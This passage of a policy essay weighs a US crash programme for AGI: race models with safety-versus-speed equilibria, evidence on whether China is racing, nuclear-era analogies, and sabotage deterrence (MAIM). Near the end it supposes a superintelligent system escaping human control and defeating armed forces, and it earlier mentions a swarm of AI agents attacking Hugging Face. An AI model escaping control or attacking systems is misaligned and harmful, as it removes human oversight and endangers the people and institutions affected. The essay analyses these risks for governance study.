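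An acceleration might also run into a shortage of something that AI cannot supply. AIs doing research would need compute for their experiments, as human researchers do, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Alternatively, AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms and at similar tasks where success is easy to check, without becoming much better at anything else. A country could then have a huge lead in AI research while its models were only slightly better at designing missiles or running a factory.

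Anthropic considers a stall unlikely and thinks it is on a path where the gains continue while people keep deciding the direction, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. That would be a large economic change, but it would not give the leader the sudden jump Aschenbrenner describes.

### Why months could matter

The value of a lead depends heavily on whether AI progress accelerates. If AI capability keeps doubling every twelve months, a country that is eight months ahead has AI about 59 percent more capable than its rival's (2 to the power of 8/12 is 1.59), and the gap is still 59 percent ten years later.

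Now suppose that the lead stays at eight months, but the first doubling takes twelve months and each one after that takes half as long as the one before. After 12 months the leader is still 59 percent ahead. After 21 months it is about 3.6 times as capable as its rival, and in the middle of the 24th month, after six doublings, it is 21 times as capable. If nothing interrupted the process, the doublings would get so short that capability would become infinite at the end of month 24, which is an intelligence explosion in the strict sense.

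In reality something, such as a shortage of chips, would interrupt the doubling. Suppose progress stops after the sixth doubling. The follower, if it can keep going, reaches the same point eight months later and the huge advantage disappears. So the leader would have eight months to do something irreversible with its advantage. That might be long enough for hacking, which needs little besides the AI and is central to Aschenbrenner's argument that a lead of months could decide the contest. It is much less clear that eight months would be long enough to build the drones and sensors needed to disarm a nuclear power, even with perfect designs. Aschenbrenner also expects robots to build factories quickly, but that would be another acceleration and would need physical materials.

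By the same calculation, a lead is more valuable for safety. The last three doublings take less than three months in total, so researchers would have only weeks to study each new generation of models. A leader eight months ahead could stop for half a year and still be ahead, but one only a month ahead would have to choose between losing the race and building something it did not understand.

### A model of the race

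*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition affects that choice. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill, *c*, set by chance between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

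Choosing between speed and precautions is like a company deciding how to divide its compute. In a sample week in July 2026, Anthropic gave about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research and development to safety work, according to Mint.

A success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A success by another team is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own.

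Take two teams with skills of 0.9 and 0.6 that know each other's skill and have an enmity of 1. Suppose the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.5, which gives it a score of 0.4. The weaker team can then win by cutting its own safety to just below 0.2. It does so because this gives it almost a 20 percent chance of success, and its rival's success is worth nothing to it. So the stronger team has to cut its safety too. It can stop at 0.3, which gives it a score of 0.6, because the weaker team could match that only by taking no precautions. The stronger team wins, with a 70 percent chance of disaster.

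If the enmity is only 0.5, the stronger team can keep its safety level at 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40 percent. The weaker team could still win by cutting its own safety to just below 0.3, but it would gain nothing, because winning that way and letting its rival win (half of 0.6) are both worth about 0.3 to it. In general, the leader's safety level is the gap in skill divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. The stronger team wins in both cases, but the race is more dangerous when the weaker team is closer in skill or minds losing more.

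Averaging over all the skills that teams might have gives the overall chance of disaster. Here it is for *μ* = 1, which makes skill and precautions equally important:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

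More teams and more enmity both make disaster more likely. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams' knowledge of their own and each other's skill is also dangerous. A team that knows it is weak will gamble, and a strong team that knows a rival is close will cut its precautions. Teams that know nothing have neither reason to take risks. But if skill counts for much more than precautions and each team knows only its own skill, extra teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take risks and the winner among many teams is unlikely to be weak.

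These percentages are not forecasts. The model doesn't let teams pause halfway or repair mistakes, and it assumes that precautions always slow a team down. It also assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards its rivals, whereas Google and OpenAI probably fear each other's success much less than Washington fears Beijing's.

### One Western project or several

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge, and Aschenbrenner wants to merge the American ones. The research organisation Forethought examines how merging would affect the race in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which it calls a rough note. Pooling the companies' compute would lengthen the lead, which could reduce racing, because a country that is far ahead has time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. The companies would also stop racing each other.

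Forethought gives several reasons to expect less from a merger than this suggests. Teams inside the merged project might still compete, and regulation could restrain the companies without a merger. Rivalry also improves safety in some ways, since companies look for faults in each other's systems and publish safety research to appear more responsible. In September 2026 the heads of both Anthropic and OpenAI urged the industry to slow down, though they disagreed about how, as Ghaffary reported in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. Such statements are easy to make, but they are some evidence that there are limits to what the companies would do to beat each other.

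Letting enmity vary between teams in the race model shows why this matters. Suppose two American companies have skills of 0.9 and 0.8 and a Chinese team has 0.6. If enmity is 1 between all of them, competition from the second American company limits the leader to a safety level of 0.1. A merger that leaves a single American team at 0.9 raises this to 0.3, and the chance of disaster falls from 90 to 70 percent. But if the enmity between the American companies is only 0.2, the second company's competition would allow the leader a safety level of up to 0.5. The Chinese team already limits the leader to 0.3, so removing the American competitor changes nothing.

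In that case the merger can help only by raising the American team's skill. If that skill rises to 1.0, the chance of disaster falls to 60 percent. But if China responds by merging its own laboratories and reaches 0.8, the gap shrinks to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 percent, which is higher than if neither country had merged its laboratories.

Forethought's main worry about the race is how China would respond. It thinks an American merger would probably prompt Beijing to speed up and try harder to steal model weights. Beijing might also try to slow the Americans down, for instance by blockading Taiwan. The American project could also lose time to bureaucracy and to having fewer independent sources of ideas. How much of this would matter depends on how far behind China is and how quickly it could respond.

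A country with a lead might also be unwilling to use it to pause. Forethought points out that if the United States merges its AI companies to beat China, politicians may find it harder to accept a pause later, even if the merger gives them a bigger lead. After years of telling Congress that every month counted, the project's leaders would have to ask for six months solely to check their work.

Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mostly because it would concentrate so much power in one project. It holds this view loosely and says it would change its mind if, for example, separate companies could not protect their model weights, or China lacked the compute to speed up much. It also puts the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, so a reader who thinks that chance is much higher would give more weight to slowing the race.

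Forethought also proposes ways to stop any single project, public or private, from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. One is to make the leader sell its rivals the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Because the rule limits the ratio between the leader and everyone else, it would still work during an acceleration, when an eight-month lead can mean 21 times as much effective compute. But each company that bought the weights would give China another place to steal them from, so a government that had merged the companies for fear of spies would be unlikely to agree.

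## Whether China is running the same race

Forethought's conclusion about merging the American companies depended partly on how far behind China is and how it would respond. Advocates of the programme tend to answer both questions by saying that the United States must beat China to AGI. That claim rests on four premises: the Chinese government is trying to build AGI, it is close enough to succeed first, a Chinese victory would be much worse than an American one, and a secret American programme would make an American victory more likely.

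The case depends on all four claims. Someone who is 70 percent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 24 percent sure that all four are true. An advocate can answer that 24 percent is enough, since people insure houses that will probably never burn down. But an American crash programme might prompt China to start its own, whereas insuring a house doesn't make a fire more likely.

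### What Beijing is trying to build

American worry about Chinese AI dates largely from 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, announced that it wanted the country to lead the world in AI by 2030. Officials then named a "national team" of companies and gave each a field. Baidu got self-driving cars, Alibaba got city management, Tencent got medical imaging and iFlytek got speech. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, an imagined debate from early 2025 between a sceptic and someone who believes China is racing to AGI, puts spending on the government's AI "megaproject" at only $300 million, spread over dozens of small research projects.

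China's leaders began to speak of AGI in spring 2023, when the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's highest bodies, called for its development. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", and a couple of months later a writer in the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, explained it as AI that can do many kinds of task. The industry ministry then made AGI a funding priority alongside the metaverse. The projects it described were to have 1,024 AI chips by 2025, when American companies were already building clusters of 100,000.

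The main statement of national strategy is now "AI Plus", which the State Council issued in August 2025. It sets targets for use, with AI agents and smart devices meant to reach more than 70 percent of their potential users by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. It contains no reference to AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. But the five-year plan of March 2026 includes a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer takes the cautious wording as a sign that Beijing has not committed to any particular approach.

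Military purchasing gives a similar picture. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 343 AI contracts that the Chinese armed forces awarded in 2020, mostly for drones, intelligence analysis, equipment maintenance and similar uses. In 2025 Reuters found about a dozen military tenders that mentioned the models of DeepSeek, the company whose cheap R1 model had alarmed American investors that January. These are signs that the armed forces are adopting AI, but they come only from contracts and tenders that the armed forces chose to publish.

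Several heads of Chinese AI companies, by contrast, say they are aiming for AGI. "Our destination is AGI," says Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described it as his company's ultimate goal. Robin Li of Baidu disagrees, saying nobody yet knows how to get there. ChinaTalk collected these statements in early 2025, and the ambition has lasted. In January 2026 Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu held a conference in Beijing called AGI-Next, where Yang spoke alongside leading researchers from Zhipu, Alibaba and Tencent, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026).

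Some Chinese talk of AGI is marketing. Zilan Qian's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki* describes an "AGI Bar" in Shanghai that jokes about being "all about bubbles", and treats AGI there as a business buzzword. Chinese laboratories define AGI as "smart enough to do human work" and regard it as one long-term goal among several, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of China's main AI conference. That is more or less what Americans mean by AGI too, though it sounds more modest than American talk of superintelligence.

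Chinese companies are spending less than American ones. In 2025 Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan ($52.4 billion) over three years for cloud and AI infrastructure, and it has since said it will spend more. The original plan comes to about $17.5 billion a year, roughly a fortieth of what the four big American companies planned for 2026. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China announced a trillion yuan ($140 billion) of support over five years, but that covers the whole AI industry, including robots and new materials.

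So in China the companies want AGI, while the government mostly wants useful AI. The United States is similar, since its government has no AGI project either. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage saying that the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies. If OpenAI's ambitions are evidence that America is racing, then DeepSeek's are evidence that China is too. But the premise about intent concerns the Chinese state, which alone could mobilise the whole country.

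Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, made the fullest case against that premise in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). He finds no support for a Chinese race to AGI in official rhetoric, investment or any concentration of resources. The story of a Chinese bid for lasting dominance through superintelligence, he writes, "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of them believe it, and some stand to gain from it. For example, according to a New Yorker report cited by Transformer, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch.

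Several works make the same argument, but they are not independent. The Transformer article is by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors and draws on their joint paper. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum rely partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh, and so does *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which they wrote with Matthew Rendall. The four works are therefore better counted as one careful reading of the evidence.

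The historian Niall Ferguson (2026), by contrast, thinks AI has produced two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers, with only money and physical limits to restrain them. The disagreement is partly about words, because Ferguson's description could be true of a contest over chips, markets and military uses even if Beijing is not racing to AGI in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's sense.

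The more serious objection to Ó hÉigeartaigh is that public evidence is a poor guide to secret plans. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that Beijing deliberates in private, so scholars have to infer its intentions from public messages and successive versions of its rules. The believer in ChinaTalk's debate also points out that Xi Jinping met Liang after DeepSeek's success, and that Gao Wen, a scientist who once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in People's Daily in February 2025 of a transition "from weak AI to strong AI". ChinaTalk nevertheless sides with the sceptic, having found no sign that senior officials expect AGI soon and no attempt to gather the country's resources behind it.

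Some signs have changed since then. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and Asia Society thinks its value rests partly on an expectation that the state will back it. Reuters reported in 2025 that Beijing had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. In July 2026, ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* included full nationalisation among three scenarios for the future of Chinese AI. However, Xi had just committed China to open-source AI in a major speech, and DeepSeek still intends to publish its weights. A government that believed a few months' lead would decide everything would be unlikely to let its best companies give their models away. So the evidence is fairly strong that Beijing is not racing to AGI now, but much weaker about what it will do in two years.

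### How far behind China is

In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Chinese companies make the leading open-weight models, so this is also a rough measure of the gap between the United States and China. The UK's AI Security Institute put two Chinese models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Trump gave a much larger estimate in September, when he told reporters that the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He did not explain where the figure came from.

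The smaller estimates of the gap, such as four months, measure how long Chinese developers take to match a score that somebody else has already reached, so they support the programme less than they seem to. A follower knows that the result is possible, can read the published research, and can train its own model on the leader's answers. None of these advantages would help it get to AGI first. If the American companies stopped releasing models, the gap might widen because there would be less to copy.

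The figures also cover only models that outsiders can test. Anthropic let a few trusted organisations use Mythos before anyone else, and companies use their newest models internally before that, so the American lead may be longer than these figures suggest. Chinese companies could be holding models back too, though this is less likely because they tend to publish their models' weights. Developers can also tune a model to do well on well-known tests. It is harder to do this for the institute's cyber tasks, but those cover only one skill and two Chinese models.

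Neither estimate accounts for how many copies of a model a country can run. If two countries have equally good automated researchers and one has five times as many chips, it can run about five times as many researchers. The actual ratio may be close to that. In Epoch AI's 2025 catalogue of AI supercomputers, about 75 percent of the computing power was in the United States and about 15 percent was in China, though the catalogue covered only a minority of the world's machines. If an intelligence explosion depends on running huge numbers of AI researchers, this ratio matters more than a four-month gap on a test.

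American export controls account for part of it. Since October 2022 Washington has barred the sale of the most advanced chips to China, and Liang said in 2024 that his problem was the chip embargo rather than money. ChinaTalk's sceptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024 but spread them over many small, underused clusters, because no investor believed in AGI enough to bring them together. Both explanations could be right. Washington has also applied the controls inconsistently. It agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China with conditions, then restricted remote access to advanced chips in November 2026.

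The controls also make it harder to judge China's intent from what its laboratories do. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on ever larger computing clusters would make little sense for Chinese laboratories, which have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If so, Beijing's focus on practical uses is partly a result of American policy, and a China with plenty of chips might become more interested in AGI. This is a good argument for keeping the controls but a weak one for the programme, because the Commerce Department can enforce controls without merging any companies.

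Electricity is the best reason to think that China could still reach AGI first. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, roughly eight times as much as the United States. Much of it was solar and wind, which usually run far below capacity, but a fraction of one year's additions could still power a project the size Berg and Ho imagined. If Chinese factories learn to make good enough chips in large numbers, the country could build data centres faster than Americans can connect theirs to the grid. That would take years, so a Chinese victory is much more plausible if AGI arrives in the late 2030s than if it arrives by 2030, as Aschenbrenner expects.

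Merging the American companies would gain about eight months, by the earlier calculation. Added to a lead of four to seven months, that makes twelve to fifteen months, which is about the lead Trump says the country already has.

### The German bomb, the missile gap and the Soviet bomb

The United States has twice raced a rival that was barely competing. The American scientists who pressed for an atomic bomb had good reasons to fear a German one. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission in December 1938, and Werner Heisenberg, a leading physicist, had stayed in Germany. The German army soon controlled uranium mines in Czechoslovakia and a plant in Norway that made heavy water, a material useful in reactors. But in early 1942 the army concluded that the research would not help it win the war soon, and gave up control of it. That June Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that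 a bomb was years away, and Speer paid for only a small reactor programme. The US Army took over the American project at about the same time.

Anyone who knew where the German physicists were could have guessed that Germany had no large bomb project. Rudolf Peierls, a German-born physicist in Britain, read the lecture lists that German universities published and noticed that most of his former colleagues were teaching their usual subjects in their usual places. By January 1944 British intelligence had concluded that Germany was doing only small-scale research. Groves wanted stronger proof, so he sent the Alsos mission into Europe behind the advancing armies. In November 1944 it found a leading German physicist's papers in Strasbourg, which confirmed the British view. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left Los Alamos when he learned that there was no German bomb to beat, but almost everyone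 else carried on.

The missile gap involved a different mistake. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, American intelligence agencies projected that the Soviets could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. They estimated what Soviet factories could produce because they knew little about what the factories were actually producing. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, made things worse by boasting that his country turned out missiles like sausages. American spy planes found very few, but they had photographed only part of the country, and the US Air Force argued that the rest were hidden. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the gap.

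After satellites had photographed most of the Soviet Union, American intelligence agencies concluded in September 1961 that it had between 10 and 25 missile launchers. Historians now put the number at about four. The missile gap had been in America's favour all along. Kennedy expanded the American force anyway, and in 1962 Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba, partly to make up for Soviet weakness. The Soviet Union then spent most of the decade building the missile force that Americans had wrongly believed it already had.

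The corresponding evidence about China would be that researchers suddenly stop publishing, companies stop releasing model weights, and the government gathers chips in a few places. So far the first two have not happened on any large scale, and Transformer finds no concerted move towards the third. Satellites can find big data centres, but they cannot show whether the machines are training an AGI or recommending videos. American intelligence about Chinese AI is therefore closer to what Groves had in 1943 than to what Kennedy had in late 1961. People inside the companies could reveal more than satellite photographs.

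The Soviet bomb shows that a country that is not racing can start once a rival proves the technology works, and can catch up sooner than expected. In 1944 the Soviet programme was only a small laboratory. Stalin ordered the full effort two weeks after the attack on Hiroshima. In July 1949 the CIA thought the most likely date for a first Soviet test was the middle of 1953, but the Soviet Union tested a bomb that August. American analysts had underestimated how far determination and stolen designs could take a country that seemed to be behind.

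China has run a secret military programme before. In January 1955, during a crisis with the United States over Taiwan, Mao Zedong approved a nuclear weapons programme. The Soviet Union withdrew its advisers in 1960, but China still tested a bomb in October 1964, when it was very poor. Xi likes to invoke that programme, but ChinaTalk saw no sign in early 2025 that he had begun anything like it for AGI.

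### How bad a Chinese victory would be

Vice President Vance has warned that if America pauses for safety, "we" could "find ourselves all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", according to Lawfare. The argument for this fear is stronger than his wording suggests. China has no free elections, its courts answer to the Communist Party, and it already uses AI to watch its citizens. Since 2023 it has required public AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Dictatorships have sometimes fallen because soldiers refused to shoot, but AI soldiers and police might never refuse. If the Party also had a decisive strategic advantage over other countries, nobody outside could bring it down either, and its rule might last indefinitely.

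*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could also empower a dictator at home. American courts and elections should make this less likely, and the premise requires only that. But the argument depends on the advantage being decisive. China already dominates the production of solar panels and batteries, which other countries treat as a serious commercial problem. A Chinese company that built AGI a few months before its rivals might cause a bigger problem of the same sort.

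The winner could also lose control of its system, in which case it would hardly matter which country had won. The same paper quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials afraid of falling behind might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, appears to have accepted the principle of taking more risk to move faster. According to Lawfare, he wrote in an order on bringing AI into the armed forces that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

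Some invented numbers show what this trade involves. Suppose that without the programme there is a 10 percent chance that humans lose control of the first superintelligence, whoever builds it, and that if they keep control, there is a 20 percent chance that it is China's. The programme halves China's chance to 10 percent, but the hurry raises the chance of losing control to 15 percent. Let losing control cost 100 and a Chinese victory cost *L*. The expected loss is

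10 + 0.9 × 0.2 × *L* = 10 + 0.18*L* without the programme, and

15 + 0.85 × 0.1 × *L* = 15 + 0.085*L* with it.

The programme is worth it only if *L* is more than about 53, so a Chinese victory would have to be more than half as bad as humanity losing control of its future. If the programme raised the risk of losing control only to 12 percent, the threshold would fall to about 22.

The calculation assumes that China would be exactly as careful as the United States, and it is hard to judge whether that is true. Chinese companies need official approval before they release AI services to the public, and Baidu waited months for it in 2023. No American statute requires anything similar. However, Chinese censors have mostly worried about politically unacceptable answers, which have little to do with the risk of losing control of AI. A free press and open scientific criticism also help expose dangerous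 systems, and the United States has more of both, though a secret programme would give up some of that advantage.

### Whether the programme would improve the odds

The programme would add months to the lead, and the state might protect that lead against theft better than companies can. Both benefits depend on China not speeding up in response. Suppose, in the example above, that Beijing starts its own crash programme in reaction, so the American effort cuts China's chance of winning only from 20 percent to 15. The programme would then be justified only if a Chinese victory were at least 95 percent as bad as losing control.

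Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give two reasons to expect such a reaction. An American programme would persuade Chinese leaders that AGI brings decisive power, which most of them do not seem to believe now, and that Washington would never agree to mutual restraint. Something like this has already happened on a small scale. In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a conference in Shanghai at the time, and a Chinese participant told the meeting that this made things very hard for people in China who wanted safety rules, according to Transformer.

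Secrecy would not necessarily prevent the reaction. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on fission. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin urging him to build one too. Leading AI researchers are much better known than nuclear physicists were, and hundreds of them could not disappear from conferences without Beijing noticing. A secret programme would also hide any evidence that the Americans were further from AGI than Chinese officials feared, so Beijing could overestimate American progress, as Washington had overestimated the Soviet missile force during the missile-gap scare. If Beijing were frightened enough, it might try sabotage instead of racing.

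A contest between two state programmes might also suit China better. America's lead rests mostly on private money, companies that can hire from anywhere, and customers who pay for much of the research. China's strengths are cheap construction, plentiful electricity and a government used to directing industry. Advocates can reply that China may start a state programme anyway, which would make an early American start valuable. That reply depends on the evidence about Beijing's intentions, which currently favours the sceptics.

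### What the two governments have agreed

The official American position is that the United States is in a race with China and is winning. In clips played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (June 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that China is second and "trailing substantially", and Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". The administration's 2025 plan treats winning mainly as getting the world to use American technology, which companies can do better in the open than in a secret programme.

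China presents itself as a supporter of international rules. In 2025 it proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, perhaps based in Shanghai, and Xi said at a summit that November that AI should be a "public good for the international community", according to Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit*. The proposal requires little of China and makes Washington look selfish, so it is weak evidence of how much restraint Beijing would accept.

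The two governments began formal cooperation when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. According to the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), they set up a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. If a swarm of American agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese company, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing quickly that nobody in the US government had ordered it. But Trump ruled out sharing the technology or "putting on brakes" because, he said, "we're leading by a lot".

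On 10 November, Bessent described a slightly more ambitious agenda. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department issued its rules on remote access to chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected.

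Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about an hour. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported a broader and vaguer statement by Xi, that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports both accounts. If Bessent's account is accurate, the understanding goes further than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither account includes a way for each country to check that the other complies.

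The dispute over chips remains open. Bessent said that the United States would keep restricting sales of the most advanced chips. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes an economist in Beijing who wants Washington to take concrete steps to undo the damage. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says that progress is much easier to make on farm trade than on AI or chips. The two presidents expect to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami.

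Trump told the wider summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not let it happen, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ*. An agreement between the United States and China to limit their largest training runs would not need a global regulator. But neither government has publicly offered such an agreement, so nobody knows whether the other would accept.

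## Whether a rival would let the programme finish

A government that expects to lose the race could try to stop the leader instead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a great power probably would. They think advocates of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence wrongly assume that China would do nothing while the United States built the means to dominate it. Dan Hendrycks runs a research charity called the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer.

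### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* predicts a standoff called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Under MAIM, nobody gets superintelligence alone, because a rival would sabotage the project first.

Each government therefore has to see when the other is getting close. Data centres, chips and the movements of leading scientists are the easiest to watch. The main danger sign is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. Hendrycks and his co-authors think this is the most likely way for a small lead to become an enormous one. It is also a likely way to lose control of the resulting AI, so even an ally might want to interfere. Recursion corresponds roughly to level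 5 on Epoch AI's scale, and Anthropic says none of its work has reached that level.

The rival threatens to sabotage the project before it succeeds, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens a whole country with retaliation after an attack. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. It argues that sabotage is feasible because frontier data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, most companies have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

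A rival government would escalate its attacks in steps, giving the other side chances to back down. It would start by spying, then covertly corrupt a training run, then openly hack a data centre or its power supply, then fire missiles at the building. Beyond that, it could attack targets unrelated to AI.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think the standoff would arise by itself, but that governments would have to maintain it. They recommend that governments tell each other which projects would provoke an attack, and learn to tell those projects from ordinary commercial services. They also want large data centres built far from cities, so that a strike need not kill civilians, and not protected so heavily that a rival sees preparation for a bid for dominance. This advice conflicts with Aschenbrenner's plan, since protecting the weights and the data centres is his main reason for wanting the programme.

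### When an attack pays

A government gains by attacking if the expected cost of the attack is below the loss it averts times the fall in that loss's probability:

attack if *C* < *L* × (*p* − *q*)

Here *C* is the expected loss from the attack, including any retaliation, and *L* is the loss if the rival succeeds. The rival's chance of success is *p* without the attack and *q* after it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American monopoly on superintelligence would do Beijing 100 units of harm. A covert cyberattack would remove 30 percent of whatever chance the Americans had of getting one, with an expected harm to Beijing of 10. A missile strike would remove 80 percent of that chance, but with an expected harm of 50, mostly because it might start a war. In the last row of the table, Beijing has trouble finding the data centres, so the cyberattack removes only 10 percent of the chance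 and the missile strike 50 percent.

| What Beijing sees | Chance it gives the Americans | Net gain from cyberattack | Net gain from missile strike | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An open programme | 40% | 12 − 10 = 2 | 32 − 50 = −18 | Cyberattack |
| Nothing unusual, because the secret holds | 20% | 6 − 10 = −4 | 16 − 50 = −34 | No attack |
| A closed programme whose progress it cannot judge | 85% | 25.5 − 10 = 15.5 | 68 − 50 = 18 | Missile strike |
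| The same, with data centres that are hard to find | 85% | 8.5 − 10 = −1.5 | 42.5 − 50 = −7.5 | No attack |

The programme's real progress could be identical in all four rows. Secrecy prevents an attack if it hides the programme's existence or location. If it hides only the progress, Beijing has to guess how far the programme has got, and a frightened government tends to overestimate it. A programme on Aschenbrenner's scale looks most likely to hide only its progress, because a government with satellites would probably notice its power plants.

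Spies could make the third case less dangerous. If Beijing had a reliable source inside the programme and learned that the true chance was 40 percent, it would give up the missile strike and return to hacking. Iraq shows that secrecy can be dangerous even for a state with nothing to hide. By 2003 Saddam Hussein no longer had the banned weapons that Washington and London accused him of keeping, but he had obstructed inspectors for years, and the two governments assumed the worst and invaded.

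On the same numbers, Beijing's incentive to attack would grow as the programme advanced. A cyberattack is worthwhile once Beijing puts the American chance of success above 33 percent, and a missile strike becomes the better choice above 80 percent.

Governments have faced this decision before, over nuclear weapons. The Kennedy administration considered ways to stop the Chinese bomb and sounded out Moscow about it. In September 1964, a month before China's first test, President Johnson and his advisers decided against an unprovoked attack. The Soviet Union hinted in 1969 that it might strike Chinese nuclear sites, but did not. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could hit back very hard. Nobody has bombed the weapons programme of a country that already had the bomb, which suggests that *C* is very high for a missile strike on the United States. But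 a first Chinese bomb did not threaten to let China dominate everyone else. Most Chinese leaders do not seem to believe now that superintelligence would let the United States do so, but if they came to believe it, *L* would be much larger than it was for Johnson.

### The Manhattan trap

The case for racing may undermine itself. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) grant its two main assumptions: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. Without the first there is little to win, and without the second no informed rival is racing. They then ask what else would be true if both held.

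The programme could provoke a war. Nuclear states feel fairly safe because they could retaliate after any attack, and a system able to take that ability away would threaten their survival. China or Russia might then prefer a limited attack on data centres or chip factories to permanent inferiority. They would have to attack before the system was finished, because a decisive advantage would make a later attack useless. Katzke and Futerman accept that a full American nuclear retaliation would be as bad for the attacker as losing the race, so their argument depends on the attacker believing that it could keep the war small. An attacker might begin with Taiwan's chip factories, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

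Another consequence is a higher risk of losing control, since a decisive lead probably requires the sudden acceleration that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also fear. A system that could defeat the Chinese armed forces could also defeat the American ones, either after escaping human control or because its controllers used it against the rest of the government. Winning the race might therefore destroy American democracy, which the race was meant to defend.

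They see three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and find a problem with each:

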